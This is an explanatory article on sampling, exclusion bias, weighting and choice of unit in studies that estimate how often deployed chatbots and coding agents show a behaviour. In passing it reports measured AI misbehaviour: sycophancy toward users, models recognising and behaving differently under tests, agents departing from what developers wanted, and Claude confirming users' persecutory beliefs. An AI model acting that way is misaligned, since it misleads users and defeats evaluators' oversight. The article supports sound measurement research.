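# Sampling design and temporal validity in studies of deployed AI behaviour

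## What a study of deployment logs measures

The company that runs an AI product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot usually stores what users type and what the model answers. A deployment log is this record of conversations, or a record of sessions in which an AI agent carries out a task for a user. Developers and outside researchers use such logs to estimate how often a released model does something of interest, such as flattering a user or pretending to have run a search. They sample conversations, have a person or another model (the grader) decide whether each one contains the behaviour, and count those that do. The result is a conduct rate, the share of the counted replies, conversations or users for which the model shows the behaviour.

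A conduct rate depends on both the model and the situations in which people use it, so it is not a fixed property of the model. A hospital's death rate similarly depends on both the quality of care and how ill the patients were when they arrived.

### What a log contains and who holds it

A chat log holds the text of both sides, the time, and usually an identifier that links one person's conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used nine months of conversations from Microsoft Bing Copilot, where account logins and cookies together identify a user. The log did not mark anyone's first conversation, so they dropped everyone who appeared in the first three months and treated the rest as new users.

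The developer's own logs are the largest source and the hardest to access. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that private companies own the vast majority of the naturally occurring data on long-term chatbot use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) mentions several reasons companies have not to share such data, including the sensitive personal and business information that users type in, the distress that some content could cause human reviewers, the risk of telling competitors about the user base, and the number of messages. In response, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built a system in which a model summarises each conversation and software groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups that contain enough separate accounts.

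Outside researchers mostly rely on conversations from people who agreed to share them. The best-known collection is WildChat, which gave website visitors free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for permission to publish the transcripts. It includes the full text of the conversations and each user's hashed IP address, country and state. Other researchers pay for existing chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used past ChatGPT or Gemini conversations that participants were paid to contribute through a data broker.

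Agent session records are the newest source, and so far they come mainly from programming. A session is one run of an agent on a task, and its record contains much more than dialogue. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, each with the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, every tool call with its result, and the amount of text processed at each step. Nearly all come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to install a logging tool and publish the output. *SWE-chat* describes these developers as early adopters.

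### Why researchers study logs as well as tests

Developers also test models before release, on prompts that they write or select. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three reasons why such tests are weak evidence of how often a behaviour will occur in use. The test set may miss whole kinds of use. Developers often choose prompts because they provoke failures, so the failure rate on them is not a direct estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic. Models can also often recognise a test, which may change how they behave.

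An experiment from Stanford and Cornell Tech shows that a model's answers to the same prompt can differ between testing and use. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared "offline" evaluation, in which a program sends a question to a model that has no memory of earlier exchanges, with "field" evaluation, in which users ask the same question through their own accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users on Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each participant pasted 13 fixed prompts into the chat window and copied the answers into a survey. For the offline evaluation, the researchers sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developers' programming interfaces.

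One of the prompts asked for five companies the user might like. Tesla appeared in 93% of offline answers but only 35% of field answers, and the clothing company Patagonia fell from 91% to 37%. The article does not specify which of the two models these figures describe. Across all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, field answers varied more than offline ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to personalisation, meaning the memories, instructions and search history that a chat product can feed to the model. That is plausible, and their simulations support it. When they added an invented user profile before the prompt offline, the answers also became more varied, often more so than in the field. But a chat product differs from a bare programming interface in other ways, such as the company's standing instructions to the model, and the study's design does not separate their effects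 from those of personalisation. The participants are also an unusual group. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), the study's preprint, reports that 1,606 people started the survey and 800 finished it. Some of those who left did not want to log in to a chatbot account.

In this experiment, the researchers wrote the prompts rather than taking them from logs, so the results leave out what people choose to ask, which is what varies most in a log. Logs record those choices, and Mitchell and colleagues rate field data well above controlled experiments for realism. But nobody assigns users to topics or models at random, so a difference between two groups of conversations is not enough to establish a cause.

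### Claims about use and claims about conduct

Researchers use deployment logs to make claims about what people ask (use) and what the model does in response (conduct), and the two kinds of claim are easy to confuse.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues this kind of reporting with regular updates on topics and purposes. Both describe how people use the model and do not measure how well it answers.

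Conduct studies assess the model's side of the transcript. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes detecting psychological risk factors from the model's replies alone, partly to protect users' privacy. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 real programming sessions for places where the agent departed from what the developer wanted.

Neither kind of claim covers what happened to the user afterwards. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* warns that a detection is not evidence that any individual was harmed.

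Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) makes claims about both use and conduct. Researchers took a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026 and reduced it to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users. The claims about use are that people asked for personal guidance in roughly 6% of these (37,657 conversations), and that 12% of the guidance conversations were about relationships. The claims about conduct come from a grader that looked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, and found it in 9% of the guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships.

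### The overall rate is a weighted average

Divide the conversations into groups so that each belongs to exactly one. Survey researchers call such groups strata (singular: stratum). They might be topics, or plans such as free and paid. Let w_k be the share of traffic that falls in stratum k, and r_k the conduct rate within that stratum. The overall rate R is then

R = Σ w_k r_k = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

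where the shares w_k add up to 1. This is an identity. It involves no assumption about models or users, and it holds for any division into strata. The shares describe use and the rates describe conduct, so R always mixes the two.

With Anthropic's figures, relationships contribute 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3 of the 9 percentage points. The other 88% of guidance conversations must supply the remaining 6 points, which puts their average rate at 0.06 / 0.88, about 6.8%. Now suppose that the model stays exactly as it is and only the share of relationship conversations changes:

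| | Share about relationships | Rate in relationship chats | Rate in all others | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 12% | 25% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Share doubles | 24% | 25% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| Share halves | 6% | 25% | 6.8% | 7.9% |

The overall rate is almost a quarter higher in the second row, although the model has not become more sycophantic on any topic. With two strata, if w₁ changes by Δw and both rates stay fixed, R changes by Δw × (r₁ − r₂), which here is 0.12 × 0.182, or 2.2 percentage points. A change in the mix therefore affects R only to the extent that the rates differ between strata.

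A change in the mix can also hide a real improvement. Halving sycophancy in relationship chats, to 12.5%, would lower R from 9% to 7.5% if the mix stayed the same, but only to 8.2% if the share of relationship chats doubled over the same period.

Over six months of 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of the tasks Copilot users brought. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute such shifts mainly to the arrival of new users with different habits.

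A stratum's rate is also an average over different kinds of conversation. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back against Claude and in 9% of those without pushback. Users pushed back more often in relationship chats (21%) than in other domains (15% on average), so part of the apparent difference between topics comes from how often users push back. A constant r_k means constant behaviour only if the mix of conversations within the stratum has also stayed constant.

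The identity also helps check published figures against each other. Anthropic's pushback numbers imply pushback in about 16% of guidance conversations and an overall sycophancy rate of about 10.4%, but the study reports 9%. Rounding explains some of the gap. The rest might come from the 15% figure, if it is an average that gives small and large domains equal weight.

### Population, frame, sample and weight

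The identity applies to a definite set of conversations, which researchers have to specify. The target population is the set the claim is about. The frame is the set researchers can draw from, and the sample is what they do draw. The unit is what they count, which may be a reply, a conversation or a user.

Williams and colleagues wanted to know how often GPT-5.4 and its predecessors misbehave in ChatGPT, so the target population was those models' ChatGPT conversations. Their sampling frame was narrower because it included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models and excluded business accounts, among others. The unit was a single model reply, and the sample was about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. They state that their rates best describe the filtered traffic in this frame.

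In a simple random sample, every unit in the frame has the same chance of selection, and the rate in the sample estimates R directly. Researchers often depart from this design because a simple random sample contains few members of any rare group. Hicke and Tomlinson wanted to study heavy users, who are rare, so they stratified users by number of active days and sampled about 250 with one day, about 250 with two, and so on up to fifty or more.

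Researchers need to weight such a sample before they can use it to describe users as a whole. A unit's weight is the number of population units it represents. Suppose 500,000 people used a product on only one day and 1,000 people used it on forty days. If researchers draw 250 from each group, a one-day user has a weight of 2,000 and a forty-day user has a weight of 4. Without the weights, forty-day users would make up half of the result instead of 0.2%. The weights in stratum k add up to the stratum's size, and dividing that size by the population size gives w_k.

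Weighting can also correct for uneven data collection. The systems from which OpenAI samples messages for its usage statistics changed over time, so its researchers weight each day's messages to match that day's true share of the month. No relative weight exceeds 1.5, so the correction is small. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men in the United States. Their 35% figure for Tesla applies to that mix of participants, and the figure for all users could differ.

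### Random error and bias

Two samples from the same frame will give slightly different rates by chance. The size of this random error is predictable. For a simple random sample of n independent units and a true rate r, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) is √(r(1 − r)/n). At a rate of 9%, it is 2.9 percentage points with 100 conversations and 0.15 points with the 37,657 in Anthropic's study. Halving the standard error requires four times as many conversations.

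Bias is error that would remain if researchers repeated the sampling many times and averaged the results. It arises when the frame differs from the target population, when some units are likelier than others to enter the sample and nobody corrects for it, or when the grader errs more in one direction than the other. More data of the same kind does nothing about it. The two errors combine as

expected squared error = (standard error)² + (bias)².

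If the true rate is 9% and the estimate is biased by 5 percentage points, the typical total error is 5.1 points with 1,000 conversations and 5.0 points with a million.

WildChat is a very large sample with this problem. After filtering, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.5 million conversations from it. Creative writing accounted for 21.6% of conversations among its least active users, against 3.5% among the least active Copilot users. That gap is 18 percentage points, while the standard error on such a share would be about 0.04 points for a random sample of a million independent conversations. Whether the gap counts as bias depends on the target population. WildChat may describe visitors to its own website well, but it is biased as a description of chatbot users in general. This bias can't be detected from the number of conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson could measure the difference because they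 also had Copilot's log.

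## Conversations left out before the analysis begins

A deployment log is usually missing a good part of the traffic before anyone samples it. Some conversations are never stored, and others are removed when a user deletes a chat or changes a setting. Analysts then exclude more to suit their research question. These losses distort the estimated rate of a behaviour if the missing conversations contain it more or less often than the remaining ones.

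### From the user's screen to the stored record

*How People Use ChatGPT*, the OpenAI study by Chatterji and colleagues, is a useful example because its exclusions are public. It drew on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* lists the exclusions. The study covered only the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro), which left out Business, Enterprise and Education accounts, as well as the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Within those plans, it excluded messages from logged-out users, users who had opted out of model training, users under 18, and deleted or banned accounts.

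Leaving out whole products has a fairly predictable effect on claims about use. In its first-quarter update, OpenAI (2026) says its consumer figures understate total workplace and educational use because they omit its enterprise and education products and Codex, its coding agent. The effect on trends is harder to predict. The Decoder attributes the growth in messages unrelated to work to changes in existing users' habits. But suppose many employers bought business accounts over the same period, and their staff moved work conversations there and kept their personal accounts for everything else. Each personal account would show less work than before, even if its owner used ChatGPT for work as much as ever. Researchers can't distinguish this from a real change of habits using consumer logs alone.

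Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT dominates personal uses, while Anthropic's Claude has the edge*, compared the OpenAI study with an Anthropic report published at the same time and noted that the two used different data and methods. Anthropic sampled a million chats from its Free and Pro plans and a million API transcripts, about half of its API traffic, while OpenAI sampled no API traffic. Some of the contrast between personal use of ChatGPT and business use of Claude therefore comes from the sampling frames, and the published figures do not show how much.

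User settings exclude more conversations. When someone opts out of training, OpenAI does not train on any of their later conversations, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and its usage studies exclude such users entirely. Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save in the user's history, are never used for training, and OpenAI deletes them after 30 days, according to its *Data Controls FAQ*. A researcher who works only with conversations cleared for training will not see them. People probably use this mode more often for private matters, such as health or a failing marriage. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, relationship chats had an unusually high rate of sycophancy.

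In the launch report for its Signals statistics, OpenAI (2026) says that it excludes users with a *declared* age under 18. A fifteen-year-old who gave a false age, or none, may still be in the data. The log therefore can't support claims about minors and is not strictly a sample of adults.

Deletions and bans probably matter most for studies of conduct, because conversations are often lost because of what they contain. OpenAI's methodology for Signals excludes deleted conversations and everything from users whose accounts it deactivated or banned. Since companies ban people for misuse, banned accounts contain a disproportionate number of the conversations needed to measure how often a model helps with prohibited requests, including many in which it did help. Removing them lowers the measured rate without any change in the model.

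A conversation that stays in the log may still be incomplete. If the log holds only text, an uploaded contract or a photograph of a rash is missing, and the grader cannot check the model's answer against the file. Researchers then have to grade without the file or drop the conversation. Dropping such conversations removes the cases in which a model could have misread an image or invented a clause.

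In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups query its logs through Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes what the groups could not see. The samples, each of about 250,000 conversations, excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. They included conversations with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Clio then dropped clusters of conversations that were too small. After the analysis, just before publication, Anthropic's staff redacted or removed clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards. These clusters accounted for between 2.96% and 4.28% of conversations in the three studies.

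Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had altered and why, and it shared most of the other material on misuse. A loss of 3 or 4% is minor for most questions, but serious for anyone counting successful circumventions, since those are the conversations that were redacted. The minimum cluster size can also exclude rare behaviours, which may never involve enough separate accounts to form a publishable group. Anthropic plans to raise these minimums substantially to protect privacy, so future studies will miss more rare behaviours.

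### Filters that analysts add

Researchers who work with public collections start from a log that someone else has already filtered, and they usually filter it again, most often by language. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) began with 1,039,785 WildChat transcripts and kept the 478,498 (46%) in English. It then removed conversations that WildChat had tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, and those in which the model refused at once and no real exchange followed. It drew 100,000 at random from the rest. These filters make sense for a study of failures that users do not notice, but the resulting rates describe ordinary English-language conversations. A reader who saw only "100,000 random WildChat conversations" would think the rates covered much more.

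Excluding conversations for technical convenience can remove a whole product from a study. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise answers, used ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots. It dropped all the Claude conversations because their format did not fit the common extraction process. These made up only 911 of 129,584 conversations, too few to change an overall figure much, but the results do not cover Claude. The study also limited its WildChat data to the United States, but not its ShareChat data. It acknowledges that differences between the two collections therefore mix the effects of geography with those of how each collection was assembled.

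Filters can also change the traffic mix among the conversations that remain. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users. It started with 553 donated transcripts, 57 from the companion app Replika and 496 from Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Removing very short transcripts and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity left 47 from Replika and 98 from Character.AI. The filter kept 82% of the Replika transcripts and 20% of the others, so Replika's share rose from 10% to 32%. If the two products behave differently, this shift alone moves a pooled rate toward Replika's.

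Studies also often exclude very heavy users. WildChat identifies users by internet address, which everyone in an office or a university may share. To deal with this, Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, roughly a fifth of the collection. Such a filter barely affects a count of users but may change a count of conversations considerably.

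Sometimes the measure requires a filter. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start. The calculation divides later use by use in the first 28 days, which cannot be done for people who sent no messages in that time, so OpenAI excludes them. The increase therefore describes people who began using ChatGPT soon after signing up.

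Topic filters tend to remove the most conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) lists the values that Claude expresses in real use, such as professionalism or transparency. The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans, and a smaller Claude model rated each one on a four-point scale from purely objective to purely subjective. They kept the 308,210 conversations (44.0%) rated in the two more subjective levels. For example, "Debug this function" is mostly objective and is removed, while "How should I architect this application?" is mostly subjective and is kept.

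The filter makes sense because a question about the capital of France gives a model little chance to express a value. It also seems to work as intended, since human reviewers checked 90 conversations and found that the model had classified 97.8% correctly. But users had submitted those conversations as feedback, so they were not a random sample of the traffic the researchers filtered.

Huang and colleagues report that Claude strongly resisted the user's values, which includes refusing a request, in 3.0% of subjective conversations. Subjective conversations were 44% of all 700,000, so the conversations known to show strong resistance make up 0.44 × 3.0%, or 1.3%, of the total. The rate in the other 56% is unknown because the filter removed them, and they may well include refusals of dangerous requests for plain facts.

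Filtering also affects comparisons between models. The same filter kept 43.1% of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% of those with Claude 3 Opus. A difference between the two models' values after filtering could come from the models or from the different portions of their traffic that the filter kept.

### The dispute over the work filter

A topic filter became a subject of public debate in August 2026, when academic researchers launched the AI Observatory. According to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the project combines seven existing datasets of conversations that people had agreed to share. Together they contain 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 users and 52 models, collected between 2023 and 2025. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-led the work, says of the companies' own usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

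The Observatory's researchers found that the filter behind the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, would drop about 48% of the Observatory's conversations. The dropped conversations contained more harassment and sexual content than those it kept. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) makes the related complaint that recent company reports do not mention erotic content at all. Readers of those reports can't tell whether such conversations were rare, fell outside the filter or the categories, or went unreported.

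Anthropic was open about the filter. Deep Ganguli, who led the company's research on social impacts, said in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that his team reduced about a million conversations to those "actually about work". This makes sense for an index of economic activity. Later editions also count other uses, and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) tracks the share of personal conversations from day to day.

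The Observatory's 24,521 conversations are enough to estimate a share near one half, but a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations would appear in only about 25 of them, spread over 52 models. The larger problem is that volunteers chose to share these conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which does not mention the Observatory, argues that public datasets lean toward casual use. As evidence, it cites the three outside studies, whose researchers first tested their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

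If the Observatory's volunteers also lean toward casual use, its 48% overstates what the filter removes from Claude's traffic. Anthropic's own data suggest that any overstatement is modest. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2025), an independent site that displays the company's figures, shows that 46.0% of chats in November 2025 were work, 34.7% were personal and 19.3% were coursework. A filter for work would remove 35% of these chats if it treated coursework as work and 54% if it did not. The Observatory's estimate is therefore plausible for Claude too, and the finding about harassment and sexual content most needs confirmation on company data. The filtered index is fair evidence about work but poor evidence about how often Claude meets, or mishandles, the kinds of conversation people have outside work.

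### How much a missing part can change a rate

Survey researchers have a general scheme for problems of this kind, total survey error, which Groves and Lyberg (2010) review in *Total Survey Error*. It follows a survey from the definition of its subject to the final figure and names the error that can enter at each step. Several of these concern who is represented:

- **Coverage error** arises when the frame omits part of the target population. A claim about all use of a model has this error if the log omits the API.
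- **Nonresponse error** arises when people in the frame do not take part. Users who opt out of training are the nearest equivalent.
- **Sampling error** is the random error that the standard error measures.
- **Adjustment error** comes from weights that correct the sample imperfectly.

The remaining sources of error concern what the researchers measure, including whether the definition captures the concept and whether the grader applies it correctly. A study's published margin of error usually covers only sampling error, which is often the smallest source of error in a log study with hundreds of thousands of conversations.

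The bias from leaving conversations out follows from the weighted average in the previous section. Let m be the share of the target population that is missing, r_kept the conduct rate among the conversations that remain, and r_missing the rate among the others. The true rate is (1 − m) × r_kept + m × r_missing, and a study of the remaining conversations reports r_kept. Subtracting one from the other gives

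bias = m × (r_kept − r_missing).

The error from excluding conversations depends on both the share excluded and the difference between the rates of the behaviour in the included and excluded conversations. If the rates are equal, there is no error, however many conversations are excluded. In an invented example, a model produces harassing text in 1% of the conversations that pass a work filter and in 3% of those that do not. If the filter excludes 48% of conversations, the true overall rate is 1.96%, almost twice the 1% that the study reports. If it excludes 5%, the true rate is 1.1%.

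Even when r_missing is unknown, it must lie between 0 and 100%, which sets limits on the true rate. For strong resistance in *Values in the Wild*, the limits are 1.3% and 57%. This range is too wide to be of much practical use, but the filtered data can't establish a narrower one for all Claude conversations without further assumptions. Narrowing it requires some knowledge of the excluded conversations, which a developer can often get by grading a small random sample of them.

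### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, expressed the same bias in a form that shows how uninformative a large dataset may be. In a population of N conversations, y is 1 for a conversation that shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 for a conversation that reached the analyst and 0 otherwise. The population average of I is f, the fraction of conversations that reached the analyst, and the population average of y is the true rate of the behaviour.

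The rate in the analyst's data is the number of conversations with both y = 1 and I = 1, divided by the number with I = 1. Dividing top and bottom by N turns this into the average of I × y over the average of I. The error is therefore

error = average(I × y) / f − average(y) = [average(I × y) − f × average(y)] / f.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of I and y, which measures whether they tend to be 1 together. A covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for a fraction f of cases is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f leaves

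error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of y. Like the weighted average, this is an identity and holds for every dataset, however the conversations came to be in it. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. In a simple random sample it differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is about 1/√N.

Suppose that a tenth of a million conversations reach the analyst, that the true rate is 1%, and that ρ is −0.005. Then √((1 − f)/f) is √9 = 3, and σ is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. The error is −0.005 × 3 × 0.0995 = −0.0015, and the estimate falls from 1% to about 0.85%. A correlation of −0.005 looks negligible, but in terms of conversations it is easier to see what has happened:

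| | With the behaviour | Without it | All | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.00% |
| Reached the analyst | 851 | 99,149 | 100,000 | 0.85% |
| Share that reached the analyst | 8.5% | 10.0% | 10% | |

Conversations that showed the behaviour were about 15% less likely than the others to reach the analyst, a difference that deletions and bans could easily produce. The usual formula gives the rate estimated from these 100,000 records a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, but the true rate is about five standard errors from the estimate.

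To find what the data are worth, set the squared error equal to the squared standard error of a simple random sample of size n*, which is σ²/n*. The σ² cancels, and

n* = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

Here the effective sample size is (0.1/0.9) × 40,000, or about 4,400, so the 100,000 records estimate the rate no better than 4,400 random ones would. The formula does not include the number of records, so ten million records with the same f and ρ would also be equivalent to about 4,400 random ones. Covering more of the population helps much more. With the same ρ, the effective sample size is 40,000 when half of all conversations reach the analyst and 360,000 when 90% do.

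Meng's own example was the 2016 US presidential election. From survey and election data, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump voters were slightly less likely than other voters to tell pollsters their choice. With that ρ, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have given an estimate of Trump's support about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

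In log studies, exclusions often remove some conversations before the developer draws a small random sample from the rest. The random draw reduces f but also brings ρ closer to zero, so on average the bias stays the same. It would therefore be wrong to keep ρ at −0.005 and put the tiny final sampling fraction into the identity. Random sampling does preserve the ratio of the two inclusion rates, 8.5% to 10.0% in the table. For a rare behaviour, the measured rate is roughly the true rate times this ratio.

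### The test on vaccine surveys

Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the data alone, because they also need the true rate. The American vaccination campaign of 2021 gave them a rare chance to calculate it, because health authorities counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared that count with three surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University ran one through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. The third, by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, collected about 1,000 a week from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random by postal address.

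In May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. Allowing for a 5% error in the official count gives ranges of 14–20 and 11–17 points. The small Axios–Ipsos survey stayed close to the count. Vaccinated people were more likely to be among the respondents to the big surveys, and the weights did not correct for this, even though Household Pulse adjusted for education and race as well as age and sex. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the 250,000 weekly Facebook responses were eventually about as informative as a random sample of 10. Dividing the variance, which is about 0.25 when uptake is near one half, by the squared error of 0.17² gives a similar figure of 8.7.

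The two large surveys also roughly agreed, so agreement between big datasets is weak evidence if both are missing similar people. Agreement between two companies' usage reports is weak evidence too, because both leave out people who opt out of training or delete their conversations.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who worked on the Facebook survey, replied in *Big Data, Big Problems* that the survey was meant to track changes over time and differences between places, and that it did this well. They also pointed out that Meng's identity treats every answer as true, so any misreporting is included in ρ, and recommended the broader total survey error approach. Both objections apply to deployment logs. A developer may care more about whether a behaviour is becoming more common than about its exact rate, and a grader's mistakes would likewise look like a selection effect.

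A trend is safe from selection bias only if the selection stays the same over time, and deletion can change the selection even when users' habits stay the same. Suppose that each month users delete 3% of the remaining conversations that show a behaviour and 1% of the others, and that the true rate of the behaviour is always 1%. An analyst who samples a year of conversations at the end of the year finds the latest ones almost complete, with a measured rate close to 1%. Twelve months of deletions have left about 69% of the oldest conversations with the behaviour and 89% of the others, so the measured rate for that period is 0.78%. A chart of the measured rates would show a false rise of more than a quarter over the year.

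## What to count and how to draw the sample

Even with a complete log, researchers can get different rates for the same behaviour, depending on whether they count replies, conversations or users, and on how they select them.

### Replies, conversations and users

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Suppose 90% of the conversations in a log have two turns and 10% have forty. The model shows some behaviour in 0.1% of the short conversations and 2% of the long ones. The rate per conversation is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

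The rate per reply is much lower. Conversations average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 replies, so if each affected conversation contains one bad reply, the rate is 0.29% / 5.8, or 0.05% of replies. The rate per user is higher. Someone who has twenty conversations in a month, each with an independent 0.29% chance of containing the behaviour, has a 5.6% chance of encountering it at least once. All three figures are correct, and researchers have to pick the one that fits their question.

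OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of mental-health distress both per weekly user and per message:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
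| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe how people use AI rather than how AI behaves, but the choice of unit matters in the same way. In the first row, the user figure is seven times the message figure. If the affected users send an average number of messages, about one in seven of their messages that week shows the signs, or one in fourteen if they send twice as many as other people. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. The figures in the second row can't be compared even this roughly, because the definition for messages is wider than the one for users.

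The unit also includes the period. Someone in crisis for one week of the year counts in only one of the 52 weekly figures but still counts in the annual figure, so the share of users would usually be higher over a year than in a single week. OpenAI warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement, including the classifier's false alarms, can change the figures considerably.

Studies of the same data can count different units. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports how many conversations contained emotional cues in a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. A companion paper on the same trial counts messages instead. Phang and colleagues count a conversation if any message in it triggers the classifier. They note that this inflates false positives in long conversations,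 which have more chances to trigger it. Message counts are also imperfect, because a person may type several questions at once but ask them one at a time by voice.

The measured rate of a behaviour depends on whether a study counts conversations or sessions. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used households' browsing records to study visits to ChatGPT. It counts 263,008 conversations, but 409,133 sessions if a return to the same conversation after more than an hour starts a new session. If a behaviour occurred in 1,000 of these conversations, in one session each, its rate would be 0.38% per conversation and 0.24% per session.

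### Sampling replies favours long conversations

In an appendix to the Clio paper, Tamkin and colleagues describe two ways to draw a sample. In the first, they take a random sample of Claude's replies, keep only the latest sampled reply from each conversation, and analyse the transcript up to that reply. In the second, they sample conversations directly and analyse each transcript up to its most recent turn. They say the first method gives long conversations more weight, while the second treats all conversations equally.

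If every reply has a probability f of selection, a conversation with m replies enters the sample with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. For small f this is close to m × f, so a conversation with forty replies is twenty times as likely to enter as one with two. Removing duplicates stops a conversation from appearing twice, but it does not remove this advantage. In the example above, long conversations make up 10% of the log but 4 / 5.8 = 69% of such a sample. If the grader reads each conversation in full, the measured rate is

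0.31 × 0.1% + 0.69 × 2% = 1.4%,

almost five times the rate per conversation. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. The gap equals the covariance between length and the behaviour, divided by the average length, so it disappears if the behaviour is equally common in short and long conversations.

The measured rate also depends on the sample size, so two teams could apply the same method to the same log and get different rates. If researchers select 10% of all replies, the sample will include 19% of the two-turn conversations and 98.5% of the forty-turn ones. The forty-turn conversations then make up 37% of the sample, and the measured rate is 0.8%.

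Some of the behaviours that most concern researchers occur in long conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for Claude conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions. In one group of severe cases, each conversation had roughly 30 to 50 or more exchanges in which Claude confirmed the user's belief that they were being persecuted. A sample of replies would greatly over-represent such conversations in an estimate of the rate per conversation.

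Tamkin and colleagues sampled a million conversations directly for their overall picture of Claude's use, but they sampled replies for their comparison of languages, which covers about 2.3 million conversations. Sampling replies gives more weight to topics that lead to long conversations, so a topic's share in one analysis is not directly comparable with its share in the other.

Researchers can correct the over-representation of long conversations by weighting each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection, provided they know its full length. With a small sampling fraction, a forty-turn conversation gets a twentieth of the weight of a two-turn one. But the transcript still ends at the sampled reply, so the grader misses anything that happened later. If one reply out of forty is selected at random, the transcript ends about halfway through the conversation on average.

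### Units for agent sessions

The choice of unit matters even more for agents, because their sessions vary widely in length. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) analysed 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from June 2026. It divides a session into turns, each of which begins with a user's request and includes everything the agent does in response. A turn consists of steps, which are single calls to the model or a tool. The median session has 3 turns and 13 tool calls, but the mean is 43.6 tool calls, and a tenth of sessions have more than 111.

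These figures limit what a sample of tool calls would contain. The shorter half of the sessions can account for at most 0.5 × 13 / 43.6, or 15%, of all tool calls, and the longest tenth must account for at least a quarter. A rate per tool call therefore mostly describes long sessions.

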